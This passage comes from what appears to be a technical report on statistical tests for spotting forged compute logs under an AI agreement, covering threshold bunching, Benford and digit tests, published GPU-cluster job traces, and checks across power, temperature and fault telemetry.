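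The idea behind the test is that pollution varies smoothly, so values slightly below 100 should be about as common as values slightly above it. If a city reports A days in a narrow band below the cut-off and B days in an equally narrow band above it, the difference can be measured in standard deviations:

z ≈ (A − B) / √(A + B).

Suppose a city reports 84 days with an index from 96 to 100 and 36 days with an index from 101 to 105. Then z = 48/√120, or about 4.4, which would rarely happen by chance. The bands have to be narrow because even a smooth distribution can slope. With wide bands, a city that usually has clean air would report more days below the cut-off than above it even if it changed no readings. Researchers usually fit a curve on each side of the cut-off and compare the heights of the two curves there.

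Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious drop in about half of the cities. The advantage of this test over digit tests is that it targets one specific kind of falsification where the incentive is strongest. It assumes only that nothing special happens at 100 apart from the reporting, so it doesn't need a complete model of real pollution.

Reported values can also bunch below a threshold because real behavior changes. If forecasters expect an air pollution index of 105, a city might close some factories for the day and bring it down to 98. The air would really be cleaner, but the reported values would still bunch below 100. This can't be distinguished from false reporting by the shape of the distribution, because both move days from just above the limit to just below it. Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious reports tended to fall on days when a false value would have been hardest to notice. Factory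 closures would not obviously follow that pattern, so it points toward manipulation, but Ghanem and Zhang describe their evidence only as suggestive.

Thresholds in an AI agreement would produce lawful bunching too. Suppose companies had to get approval for any training run above 1,000,000 chip-hours. Many would plan runs of 950,000 or 990,000 to avoid the delay, so an accurate log would contain far more runs just below the limit than just above it. Cluster users behave similarly when a queue accepts only jobs shorter than 24 hours. Splitting a large run into two smaller ones may violate the intent of the agreement, but each log record could still be accurate.

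To tell whether an operator stayed under the limit or falsified the log, the inspector needs a second measurement that the operator would also have to falsify. If a run used 990,000 chip-hours at an average of 400 watts per chip, the chips consumed 396,000 kilowatt-hours. If their energy counters add up to 460,000 kilowatt-hours at the same average power, the run used about 1,150,000 chip-hours and the log understates it. Comparing many runs would be better still. If companies respect the limit, their energy use should fall along with their chip-hours. If they falsify entries, the energy use and recorded chip-hours would disagree only for runs recorded just below the limit.

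### Forgeries that nobody found

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed something, so they are a poor guide to how often the tests work. Suppose operators forge 100 logs. In 40 of them, a person typed the numbers and left uneven last digits, and a digit test catches 36. The other 60 were generated by a program good enough to evade the digit test, and inspectors catch three of these by other means. The digit test then appears to have a sensitivity of 92%, because it caught 36 of the 39 known forgeries, but its true sensitivity is 36%. Any later study would count the 61 undetected logs as genuine, which would also distort its estimate of how genuine logs behave.

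Official findings provide only a small sample. Travis notes in *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* that the office released seven findings in 2016. Its director at the time explained that some cases end without a finding of misconduct and others close for other reasons. A small number of findings is therefore weak evidence of how much fabrication takes place, and the cases that produce a finding may be the ones with the clearest evidence.

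Published cases also tend to report the test that worked. Pitt and Hill recommend that once someone suspects manipulation, the statistician should look for whichever test reveals it. This is reasonable when there are strong suspicions and good controls, as in their study. But if an inspector did this with every log, each log would eventually fail some test. Analyses that found nothing, and false accusations that were cleared up in private, are seldom published. The Imanishi-Kari decision is an unusually detailed public record of statistical evidence that failed.

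Access to the data matters as much as the choice of test. The car-insurance paper was published in 2012. A simple histogram would have shown the odd distribution of its mileages, but the fabrication became public only in 2021, after the researchers had posted the data file. An inspector who received only monthly totals from a cluster could miss an equally crude forgery.

Finally, the known forgers mostly had little reason to expect a statistical audit. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* assumes this of whoever altered the mileages, which would explain why they used simple spreadsheet functions and left half a column in a different font. By contrast, an operator who forges a log for an inspector knows from the start that someone will examine it.

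## Patterns in real job durations, sizes and submission times

To recognize a forged log, an inspector needs to know what genuine ones look like. Several organizations have published their job logs or described them in detail.

The most recent data come from Perlmutter, a supercomputer with 7,168 GPUs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, analyzed 75,703 jobs that ran there in March 2025. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, studied 7,399 jobs on a university cluster with 319 GPUs, using data collected in fall 2024. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe an 800-GPU cluster in Japan during a period when one project was using all of it to develop medical language models.

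The comparison with Acme also includes two older traces, Helios and Philly. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes Helios, a group of four clusters at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and compares it with Philly, a Microsoft cluster.

| Cluster | Period | GPU jobs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | October–December 2017 | 103,467 | Mean 7.9 hours |
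| Helios | April–September 2020 | 1.58 million | Mean 1.8 hours, median 3.4 minutes |
| Acme | March–August 2023 | 684,000 | Median 2 minutes |
| University cluster | 10 days in fall 2024 | 7,399 | Median about 2 hours |
| SAKURAONE | Early 2025 | Not published | Mostly tens of minutes or less |
| Perlmutter | March 2025 | 75,703 | Mean about 55 minutes on one machine, about 2 hours on several |

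No leading AI company appears to have published a job-by-job log from 2025 or 2026. The closest accounts come from ByteDance. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *BootSeer*, summarize more than 28,000 jobs submitted to one of its clusters in a week, but give averages and examples instead of job records. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month and a one-month pretraining job on a 9,600-GPU cluster. Researchers still rely on the older traces. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) cites Philly, Helios, Acme and Alibaba's 2020 PAI trace as its examples of production GPU clusters.

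### Durations

The median job was about 60 times longer on the university cluster than at Acme. One reason is that chemists and chemical engineers submitted about two thirds of the university's jobs, while most of Acme's GPU jobs were short tests of language models.

These figures also depend on which jobs are counted. Cankur and colleagues left out jobs shorter than three minutes, because such jobs give too few sensor readings to analyze. The same rule would remove more than half of Acme's GPU jobs. An inspector has to apply the same filters to two logs before comparing them.

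Retries caused a similar problem in Philly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the mean duration in Philly was 12.8 times that in Acme, and suggests that Acme's jobs were shorter because of faster chips, more chips per job, many short tests and frequent failures. But when a job failed in Philly, the scheduler tried it again and counted all the attempts as one job. The longest job took about 60 days over three attempts, and the successful attempt took about 25 of those days. Hu and colleagues calculate that counting each attempt separately lowers Philly's mean from 28,329 seconds to 17,398. That would reduce the ratio from 12.8 to about 8.

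In these logs, most jobs are short and a few are extremely long, so the mean duration is far above the median. In Helios, it is 32 times as large. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its rare large values account for much of the total. *Dispatching Odyssey* (Yildiz, Rolich and Baiocchi, 2025) gives an extreme example, using the processor time, rather than the duration, of 4.4 million jobs from one Google cluster in May 2019. The mean was 10.83 seconds, but one job in 10,000 used more than 4,974 seconds, and the largest 0.1% of jobs used 67.6% of all the processor time.

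A forger's script might draw its values from an exponential distribution instead. With the same mean, only one job in 10,000 would then exceed 100 seconds. The share of the total belonging to the largest fraction q of jobs would be

q · (1 + ln(1/q)),

which is 0.8% for the largest 0.1%. The gap between 0.8% and 67.6% is so wide that an inspector wouldn't need an exact model of genuine jobs to notice it.

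Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because totals in heavy-tailed data depend on very few jobs. One three-month training run can dominate a log's total, and the next genuine log may not contain one, so percentiles are safer to compare than means. In the Google data, 99% of jobs used less than 32 seconds, 99.9% less than 453 and 99.99% less than 4,974. The threshold grew by a factor of 11 to 14 each time the share of jobs above it fell tenfold. With an exponential distribution, it would rise by about 25 seconds each time.

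### Time limits and Benford's law

Time limits can keep job durations from following Benford's law, even when the durations are spread this widely. Suppose a log has 10,000 jobs, of which 9,500 follow the law and 500 ran until the scheduler stopped them at a 24-hour limit, or 86,400 seconds. About 486 of the 9,500 durations start with 8, and the 500 stopped jobs bring the total to about 986. The share of durations starting with 8 is then 9.9%, compared with the expected 5.1%.

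The chi-square statistic has a simple form in this case. If f is the share of jobs stopped at the limit and b is Benford's frequency for the limit's leading digit, every digit loses a fraction f of its usual share, and the limit's digit then gains f. Adding up the nine terms gives

χ² = n · f² · (1 − b)/b.

Here that is 10,000 × 0.05² × 0.949/0.051, or about 464, compared with a 5% threshold of 15.5. With the usual chance variation added, just 64 stopped jobs out of 10,000 would raise the typical value to the threshold.

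The result depends on the unit of time, because the same limit begins with a different digit in each:

| Unit | The limit in that unit | Share of its leading digit | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 86,400 | 5.1% rises to 9.9% | 464 |
| Hours | 24 | 17.6% rises to 21.7% | 117 |
| Minutes | 1,440 | 30.1% rises to 33.6% | 58 |

The log fails in all three units, though by very different margins. It would pass in all three by Nigrini's measure, the mean absolute deviation. In seconds, that deviation is 0.0105, below his cut-off of 0.015.

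Such limits are common. Cankur and colleagues found no job longer than 48 hours on Perlmutter, because its queue rules don't allow any. Jobs stopped at 48 hours (172,800 seconds) add to the durations that start with 1, which are already common. If 5% of 10,000 jobs reached that limit, χ² would be 58, an eighth of its value for the 24-hour limit. Cankur and colleagues don't report how many jobs reached it.

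On the university cluster, 34.2% of jobs ran until their time limits. Sheinberg and colleagues also found that the distribution of durations jumps at certain values, probably because many users choose the same limits. If the stopped jobs were divided equally among limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 hours, the excess would be less obvious in a chart, because these limits start with six different digits when written in seconds. But χ² would still be about 675 for the 7,399 jobs, even if all the other jobs followed Benford's law. An inspector could use the status column to remove the stopped jobs first, but the rest might not follow the law.

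The durations of GPU jobs in Helios might follow Benford's law. These jobs rarely reached a time limit. If their durations were lognormal, a mean 32 times the median would imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 decades, and the departure from Benford's law would be negligible. CPU-only jobs are less likely to follow it. In Earth, one of the four Helios clusters, nearly 90% of them ran for one second, so at least that share would have a leading digit of 1. These are predictions from the reported durations, as nobody appears to have published a Benford test of cluster job logs.

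A time limit can also help the inspector. On a cluster with a 48-hour limit, a three-month training run would have to be a chain of at least 45 jobs, each starting from the progress that the previous one saved. A forged log that lists the run as a single job would violate the limit.

### Job sizes

Small jobs greatly outnumber large ones in every log in the table. On the university cluster, 95% of jobs requested a single GPU. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs ran on a single machine, but none is logged as using one GPU, because the scheduler always allocates all four of a machine's GPUs, even to users who ask for fewer. A genuine log from one cluster could therefore look impossible if it were checked against the job sizes of the other.

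Large jobs usually use most of the GPU time. In Acme's Kalos cluster, jobs with 256 or more GPUs used over 96% of it. On SAKURAONE, the 3.3% of jobs that ran on at least 17 eight-GPU machines used 73.3% of GPU time. In Helios, fewer than 10% of jobs used eight or more GPUs, but they accounted for about 60% of GPU time.

PAI is an exception, because its single-GPU jobs took over 68% of GPU time. Alibaba used that cluster to run finished models as well as train them, and let users request a fraction of a GPU, so the average request was 0.7 GPUs. A log in which small jobs use most of the chip time therefore isn't necessarily forged, but it would be surprising from an operator who claims to have trained a large language model on the cluster during that period.

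Users also prefer GPU counts that are powers of two, which made up most requests in Helios. A script that chose every whole number from 1 to 64 equally often would pick a power of two only 11% of the time (7 numbers out of 64), so counting the powers of two would reveal it. The preference may not extend to the largest jobs. Li and colleagues mention ByteDance jobs on 4,864 and 11,520 GPUs. Neither number is a power of two, but both are multiples of eight, and the larger job ran on 1,440 machines with eight GPUs each. For very large jobs, the number of GPUs per machine is probably a better guide than powers of two.

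### Failures and cancellations

In real AI development, users often stop important training runs early, whereas someone inventing a log might mark them as completed. Hu and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of Helios jobs with 64 or more GPUs finished successfully, and that users canceled roughly 70%. On SAKURAONE, canceled jobs used 73.5% of all GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that the best length for a training run is hard to know in advance, so users set a high maximum and stop the run when the model no longer improves or the attempt looks unproductive.

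Acme's logs fit the same pattern, since completed jobs took only 20–30% of GPU resources. If nearly every large run in a questioned log finished successfully, the inspector would have reason to ask how the operator managed it. The university cluster differs, with 60.7% of jobs finishing and users canceling only 2%, perhaps because its users mostly do other kinds of research.

Failures are frequent in most of these logs, but the share of GPU time taken by failed jobs varies widely, from over a third in Philly to 9.3% in Helios and 0.3% on SAKURAONE. On SAKURAONE, 16.9% of jobs failed, but most of these failed early and so used little GPU time. An inspector could check whether failed jobs in a questioned log also tend to end early by comparing their durations with those of successful jobs of similar size. A forger who assigns the failed status at random would give both groups the same distribution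 of durations.

The share of GPU time lost to failures also depends on how the scheduler records restarts. Li and colleagues report that the job on 4,864 GPUs started up 26 times in 21 hours, including ten times for debugging. If each startup created a new row, the log would show 26 runs of the same size, lasting less than 50 minutes on average. If the scheduler handled retries as Philly's did, the log might show one 21-hour job. The inspector needs to know how the operator's scheduler recorded restarts before deciding that a log has too few failures.

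### Repeated jobs

Cluster users tend to run similar jobs many times, changing a setting or fixing an error between attempts. In Helios, a job's duration was strongly related to its name, user, number of GPUs and submission time. Hu and colleagues used these relationships to predict how long new jobs would take. They combined a machine-learning model's prediction with an estimate based on the same user's earlier jobs with similar names. In simulations, a scheduler that used these predictions cut waiting times by a factor of up to 20.

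An inspector could measure how much of the variation in duration lies between users. Let y be the logarithm of a job's duration, ȳ the average of y over all jobs, and ȳᵤ the average for user u, who ran nᵤ jobs. The share is

η² = Σ nᵤ(ȳᵤ − ȳ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²,

where the first sum is over users and the second over jobs.

If durations were unrelated to users, η² would still average (k − 1)/(n − 1) by chance, where k is the number of users and n is the number of jobs. For the university cluster's 150 users and 7,399 jobs, that is 149/7,398, or about 2%. A script that ignores the user when assigning durations would produce a value close to this, while a genuine log should have a much higher one. None of these studies reports η², so estimating how much higher would require a reference log.

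The test needs user codes that stay the same throughout the log. An operator might change them every week for a legitimate privacy reason, which would prevent the inspector from linking a user's jobs across weeks. A more careful forger could also pass the test by giving each invented user a typical job duration.

### Submission times

Computer programs submit many jobs on a schedule. In *Beyond Poisson*, Juan, Li and colleagues studied about 668,000 jobs submitted to a Google cluster of 12,500 machines over 29 days in May 2011. They grouped the jobs by type, such as a recurring backup, and measured the time between consecutive submissions of each type. About 78% of job requests recurred at regular intervals, with some noise. Common intervals were 4, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes and one hour.

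In their model, the ith submission of a job type arrives at

tᵢ = i·τ + εᵢ,

where τ is the period and εᵢ is a random delay. The delay follows a log-logistic distribution, for which the probability of a delay of t or less is

P(ε ≤ t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)).

The median delay is α, and β controls the spread. This distribution allows an occasional very long delay, which an exponential distribution would make too rare.

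The delays in this model don't accumulate. If a job submitted every ten minutes arrives 40 seconds late, the next one is still due at its usual time. A forger might instead generate each submission time by adding ten minutes and a random delay to the previous one. With an average delay of five seconds, the schedule would slip by 12 minutes over a day's 144 submissions. Some genuine scripts slip in the same way because they wait ten minutes after finishing each submission, so the inspector should check how the operator's scripts work before treating the slippage as evidence of forgery.

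Schedules also affect the minutes and seconds in the log. A script that runs every ten minutes from the start of the hour produces submissions at 14:00, 14:10 and 14:20. If it always takes two seconds to submit the job, every timestamp ends in 2. Suppose such scripts submit 300 of 1,000 jobs, and the other 700 have uniform last digits. The formula for time limits, with b = 0.1, gives a χ² of 1,000 × 0.3² × 9 = 810. The log would easily fail the terminal-digit test even though every timestamp is correct.

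Longer delays hide this pattern in the seconds but leave it in the minutes. If we assume for simplicity that the delays are normal with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the last digit of the timestamp would be practically uniform. The pattern within each minute would be weak, with a ripple of about 22% by the formula used earlier for last digits, but the submissions would still bunch clearly around every tenth minute. Google's delays were of this kind, ranging from seconds to minutes. An inspector looking for scheduled jobs should therefore compare the times between a job's submissions as well as the digits.

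Some jobs also arrive in linked pairs. In one pair that Juan and colleagues describe, the second job usually followed the first by about 1.5 seconds, but by about 16 seconds between 6 a.m. and 2 p.m. Both jobs arrived roughly once an hour, and the intervals between arrivals of one job correlated at 0.99 with those of the other. If an operator deleted some jobs to hide them, their partners might remain in the log.

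Even with so many scheduled jobs, the submission rate varied widely. Google's cluster received an average of 960 jobs an hour, with a standard deviation of 336. The index of dispersion, which would be 1 for a Poisson process, is 336²/960, or about 118. Submissions fell at weekends and jumped to 3,152 in one hour on a Thursday night. That burst was part of the genuine trace, though it could look like a block of inserted records.

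Submission times also reflect people's daily routines. In Helios, GPU job submissions were lowest at night and dipped slightly around noon and 6 p.m., when users were presumably eating. Utilization was only 5–8% lower at night, because jobs submitted during the day were still running. A forger would get this wrong by making the number of running jobs follow office hours as closely as submissions do. The daily cycle also depends on where the users live. Helios users were all in one time zone, so a company with offices on three continents might not show the same pattern and might have no quiet hours.

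### What carries over from one cluster to another

Assuming that clusters resemble one another has misled researchers. In *On the diversity of cluster workloads and its impact on research results*, Amvrosiadis, Park and colleagues (2018) report that more than 450 publications had used Google's 2011 trace. They compared it with four others, two from private companies' clusters and two from scientific supercomputers. The private clusters ran data analysis and should have resembled Google's more closely, but they had more in common with the supercomputers. An inspector who used Google's log as the reference for one of those private clusters might have rejected a genuine log.

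Three broad features are the most likely to carry over to other clusters: durations vary enormously, small jobs outnumber large ones, and submissions don't follow a Poisson process. These appear on clusters with different owners, chips and kinds of work, so a log without them is suspicious even if no reference log from a similar cluster exists. The relationship between users and durations probably carries over too, since people repeat their work everywhere, but the evidence for it here comes mainly from Helios. Frequent cancellation of large jobs seems typical of AI development and not of clusters in general.

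Exact values for typical durations, time limits, chip counts and failure rates mostly don't carry over from one cluster to another, because they depend on a cluster's settings and on what its users are doing. Even clusters that train language models can differ. On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of jobs using 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week, while at Acme fewer than 5% of pretraining jobs lasted more than a day, partly because they failed so often.

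Clusters belonging to the same operator may be more alike. The four Helios clusters had similar distributions of GPU job durations, although their other jobs differed widely. A log from another of the operator's clusters might therefore be a good reference, if the inspector has reason to trust it.

A log can also be compared with an earlier one from the same cluster, but a cluster's work can change within weeks. SAKURAONE's users ran large training jobs from mid-January to early March 2025, and from mid-February they increasingly ran medium-sized jobs to adapt the trained models. Logs from January and March would therefore differ greatly even if neither was forged. In Helios, the number of single-GPU jobs also changed sharply from month to month. One cluster ran almost twice as many GPU jobs in July as in May or June, yet it was slightly less busy. Jobs using several GPUs are better for comparison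 because their number was much steadier and they took most of the GPU time.

For a cluster unlike any in the public record, the inspector could start from the scheduler's configuration, which sets time limits, how jobs share machines and how retries are handled. If the configuration limits jobs to 48 hours and allocates only whole eight-GPU machines, the log should contain no 60-hour jobs and no 12-GPU allocations. These rules can change during the period the log covers, so the inspector also needs the dates of any changes.

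## Patterns in utilization, power and fault records

A three-month training run on 9,600 chips may take up a few dozen rows of a job log. With one reading per chip every 15 seconds, its telemetry would contain about five billion readings of each quantity measured. An operator who invents the run has to invent those readings too, and make them agree with one another and with the job log.

### What a utilization reading measures

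On NVIDIA chips, utilization is the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. It doesn't measure how much of the chip the program used. An A100 chip has 108 processing units, and Sheinberg and colleagues found that a program using one of them could produce a 100% reading. A genuine log can therefore show high utilization with low power.

How steady a log looks also depends on how often the software takes readings. Perlmutter recorded one every 10 seconds, Acme every 15, and Philly and Helios every 100. Sheinberg and colleagues compared several rates and found that readings 10 seconds apart hid deep drops in activity that were obvious at 10 readings a second. A questioned log can therefore look more or less steady than the reference log just because its readings were taken at a different interval.

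First-digit tests don't suit a percentage with a fixed maximum. Readings of 99 and 100 start with different digits, although the chip is doing almost the same work. This matters for AI clusters because median utilization was 97% and 99% in the two Acme clusters. Recording idle time instead would turn 97% into 3%, which changes the first digit but not the information. Last-digit tests don't suit these readings either, because every fully idle or fully busy reading ends in 0.

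On Perlmutter, GPU utilization varied with job size. Cankur and colleagues averaged it over each job, leaving out jobs that averaged below 1%. The median was 38% for jobs with up to four GPUs and 45% for those with five to eight. Small jobs had lower utilization partly because the scheduler allocates whole machines, and 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. The median was highest, at about 47–48%, for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs, and fell to about 20% above 512, perhaps because the GPUs spent more time waiting for one another. A forger who assumed that the largest jobs have the highest utilization would therefore produce unrealistic logs for Perlmutter. However, Acme's much higher readings show that these percentages don't apply to clusters that train language models.

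Another of their findings looks useful but isn't. They measured how unsteady a GPU was by

1 − (average utilization / highest utilization).

Among jobs that averaged over 70% GPU utilization, 88.9% scored below 0.30, while 66.3% of jobs that averaged under 30% scored above 0.70. But utilization can't exceed 100%, so a GPU that averages 75% can't score above 0.25. Invented percentages would show much the same pattern, so the pattern is poor evidence that a log is genuine.

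### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip works on its own data and then exchanges results with the others. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that computing takes much more power than communicating, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step.

Less frequent events interrupt this rhythm. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that power can swing from peak to idle within milliseconds at checkpoints, start-up, shutdown and synchronization. Developers also test the saved models. At Acme they did this in separate short jobs, usually submitted in batches, so a checkpoint in the telemetry might precede a burst of small jobs in the job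 log. When a fault stops the run, all its chips sit idle until it restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps.

The length of a step also drifts, for several reasons that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) collects from earlier work. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one slow component delays the whole run. Overheating or network congestion can cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift it by another 1–2%, according to Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. A run whose steps all take exactly the same time for months would therefore be suspicious.

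The clearest published measurement comes from the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied. A 16-GPU job there, probably training an AI model, repeated a seven-second cycle for 12 hours with almost no variation. Its GPUs were idle for one second of each cycle.

Figures for larger clusters are less direct. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of H100 chips in which power swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. It calculates the size of the swing as 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 chips, by assuming that each chip falls from 700 watts to its idle level of 100 and that the power supply loses 10%. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a model in which power drops by about 30% during communication, which would make the swing about 23 megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems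 Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a similar range, tens of megawatts with periods of one to 20 seconds, and adds that faster fluctuations, 5 to 30 a second, may occur within the high-power phase.

Evidence from outside the clusters supports the shorter periods. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI datacenters to grid oscillations with a period of about one second. The megawatt figures are harder to check. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) found that almost all simulation studies of these swings use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from telemetry, because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary.

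### How to find a rhythm in the readings

Autocorrelation shows a repeating pattern as a series of peaks. Suppose telemetry records the seven-second job once a second, with six busy readings followed by one idle reading in each cycle. The autocorrelation is close to 1 at lags of 7, 14 and 21 seconds, and about −0.17 at the lags between them.

A frequency spectrum is more useful when several rhythms overlap. (One four-GPU job on the university cluster had bursts of communication about once a minute within a longer pattern of about 17 minutes.) The spectrum measures how strongly the readings follow a wave of each frequency f:

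S(f) = |Σ (xₜ − x̄)·e^(−2πift)|² / n,

where xₜ is the reading at time t, x̄ the average and n the number of readings. The seven-second job has a peak at 1/7, or 0.143 cycles per second, and smaller ones at multiples of that frequency.

Most cluster telemetry is too slow to record these rhythms directly. With readings 15 seconds apart, the seven-second job completes two cycles in 14 seconds, so each reading falls one second later in the cycle than the one before. It takes seven readings to get back to the same point, and the job appears to have a period of 105 seconds. This effect is called aliasing. If Δ is the time between readings, the apparent frequency is

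f′ = |f − m/Δ|, where m is the whole number nearest to fΔ.

If each step slows by 1%, to 7.07 seconds, the apparent period rises from 105 seconds to 123. An inspector who knows the sampling interval can calculate a short list of possible step lengths from the apparent period, then check whether the operator's own records of the run include one of them.

A one-second cycle may not show up in power readings at all. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. Over the 15 steps between readings, this variation accumulates and reduces the correlation between consecutive readings to only about 0.05. Genuine power readings could then look like independent draws from a random-number generator, so temperature, which changes more slowly, is a better choice for the independence test described earlier.

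Averaging can also remove a rhythm. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe power monitoring on a Meta cluster with 83,000 GB200 chips. The power supplies there average their measurements over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a wave of frequency f by

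|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

With τ = 1, a seven-second wave keeps 97% of its size, while a one-second wave vanishes completely.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how often a separate power meter would have to take readings to distinguish a training run from a cluster serving customers. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Logs with readings 10 or 15 seconds apart would therefore rarely reveal a training run that an operator had relabelled as customer service. Even with a fast meter, the method detects only a repeating schedule, which some bulk processing of customer requests also has.

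### Power, heat and energy

Cankur and colleagues measured how closely power and temperature follow utilization across Perlmutter jobs. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the jobs' rank order and doesn't require a straight-line relationship. Average utilization had a correlation of 0.78 with power and 0.77 with temperature. Some other pairs were much more closely correlated, such as the amounts of data that GPUs sent and received over the fast links within a machine. Their correlation was 0.99, because each transfer is sent by one GPU and received by another.

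Those correlations compare job averages, so they don't show how the quantities change from moment to moment. Power can change in milliseconds, but temperature takes longer because the metal and coolant have to warm up. In the simplest physical model,

dT/dt = (T₀ + R·P − T) / τ,

where T is the chip's temperature, T₀ that of the coolant, P the power, R the eventual rise in degrees per watt, and τ now the chip's response time. Suppose τ is 30 seconds, and a chip at 30 °C starts a job that would eventually bring it to 60 °C. It reaches about 42 °C after 15 seconds, 49 °C after 30 and 56 °C after a minute.

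The model also predicts which rhythms will appear in the temperature column. For a power swing with period p, the temperature swing is smaller than it would be if each power level lasted indefinitely, by a factor of

√(1 + (2πτ/p)²).

In the example, that factor is about 27 for a seven-second cycle and 188 for a one-second cycle. At either speed, alternating between two power levels that would eventually produce temperatures 20 degrees apart would change the temperature by less than one degree, and a sensor that rounds to whole degrees might not show the change. A 17-minute cycle would appear almost in full, about 30 seconds late.

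To test for the lag, the inspector can correlate power with temperature at the same moment, then with temperature one, two or more readings later. With these numbers and a 15-second interval, the correlation should be strongest one or two readings later. If a script calculated each temperature from the power in the same row, the correlation would be strongest with no delay. The actual response time depends on the chip and its cooling, so the inspector would have to measure it on similar hardware.

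The energy counter allows another check. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts for 0.8 seconds and 100 watts for 0.2 seconds in every step, and its sensor reports nearly instantaneous power. If the log records a row every 15 seconds, the power readings switch between 700 and 100 watts, but the counter rises by about 8.7 million millijoules each time because it adds up the energy from about 15 whole steps. A forger who multiplied each power reading by 15 seconds would make the counter rise by 10.5 million millijoules in some rows and 1.5 million in others. The power and energy values within each row would agree, but the counter's increases would vary when they should be steady.

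### Faults and interruptions

A large training run should also leave a record of hardware faults. In 2024, Meta reported that a Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If each chip fails independently at the same rate, the average time between stops is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a run on 4,000 chips would stop about every 12 hours. Newer chips and better recovery software may reduce the number of stops, but a large run's log with none would need an explanation.

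Not every restart comes from a hardware fault. At Meta's rate, the 4,864-GPU ByteDance job described earlier would have had about two unexpected stops, but it started up 26 times. Debugging and software problems probably account for most of the difference.

Times to failure vary widely. At Acme, 54 jobs failed because of errors in NVLink, the connection between GPUs. They had run for an average of 868 minutes, with a median of 155. If the failure rate were constant, times to failure would follow an exponential distribution, and the same average would give a median of about 602 minutes. A single constant rate would be a poor model because the jobs differed in size and some failed soon after starting. A forger who used one would produce too few early failures and too few very late ones.

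Someone placing faults by hand might instead space them too evenly. For exponentially distributed gaps between faults, the standard deviation equals the mean. With 419 gaps, the ratio of standard deviation to mean would vary by about 0.05 through chance, so a ratio of 0.7 would be six standard deviations too low. Clustering in real faults pushes the ratio above 1, which makes even spacing still more suspicious.

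Ferreira and Levy (2021), in *Characterizing Memory Failures Using Benford's Law*, tested the first digits of the times between memory faults. The data covered May 2011 to May 2016 on Cielo, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with about 8,500 machines and conventional processors. Some faults were correctable, meaning the hardware could repair the resulting errors, while uncorrectable faults halted the machine. The times between uncorrectable faults, in seconds, appeared to follow Benford's law, but those between correctable faults fitted less well.

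Ferreira and Levy suggest that the logging method caused the difference. A machine recorded an uncorrectable fault when it restarted, so the log was unlikely to miss one. Software detected correctable faults by checking the hardware's registers at intervals, and a single fault could produce enough errors to overflow the storage, so some events may be missing and others may have the wrong time. If the software checked every five minutes, for example, every recorded gap between events would be a multiple of 300 seconds, and none could fall between 100 and 199.

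This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Cielo had two types of memory, DRAM and SRAM. The gaps between faults fitted Benford's law for uncorrectable SRAM faults and correctable DRAM faults, but not for uncorrectable DRAM faults or correctable SRAM faults. Ferreira and Levy think there may have been too few uncorrectable DRAM faults for a good fit. They could not explain the poor fit for SRAM, where the faults were correctable and correctable faults were plentiful. They judged the fits by comparing charts and could not publish the number of faults, so readers can't calculate how much of the mismatch could be due to chance.

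Their theoretical results are easier to interpret. They compared Benford's law with three distributions that engineers use for failures, including the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k controls how clustered the failures are. With k = 1 it is the exponential distribution, and smaller values give more very short and very long gaps. The ripple, used earlier to measure the departure from Benford's law, is approximately

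2·√(πa / sinh(πa)), where a = 2π / (k·ln 10).

That gives 11% for k = 1, 3% for k = 0.75 and less than one part in a million for k = 0.25, the lowest value tested. The gaps between clustered faults can therefore follow Benford's law almost exactly, but so can gaps that a forger's script draws from the same distribution.

Comparing fault records with other telemetry is probably a stronger test. If one chip reports a serious error and stops, the others in the job have to wait for it, so power should fall across all of them at about the same time. The job log should then show a failure or a restart. A forger who adds error codes to make a log look realistic would also have to change the power, temperature and energy readings of thousands of other chips.

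### Physical limits and operator settings

The inspector can rely most on relationships that no software setting can change. A chip can't heat up before it draws power, and its energy counter has to match the power it drew. The repeating pattern of a training run is less reliable evidence because the operator may have legitimate reasons to remove it.

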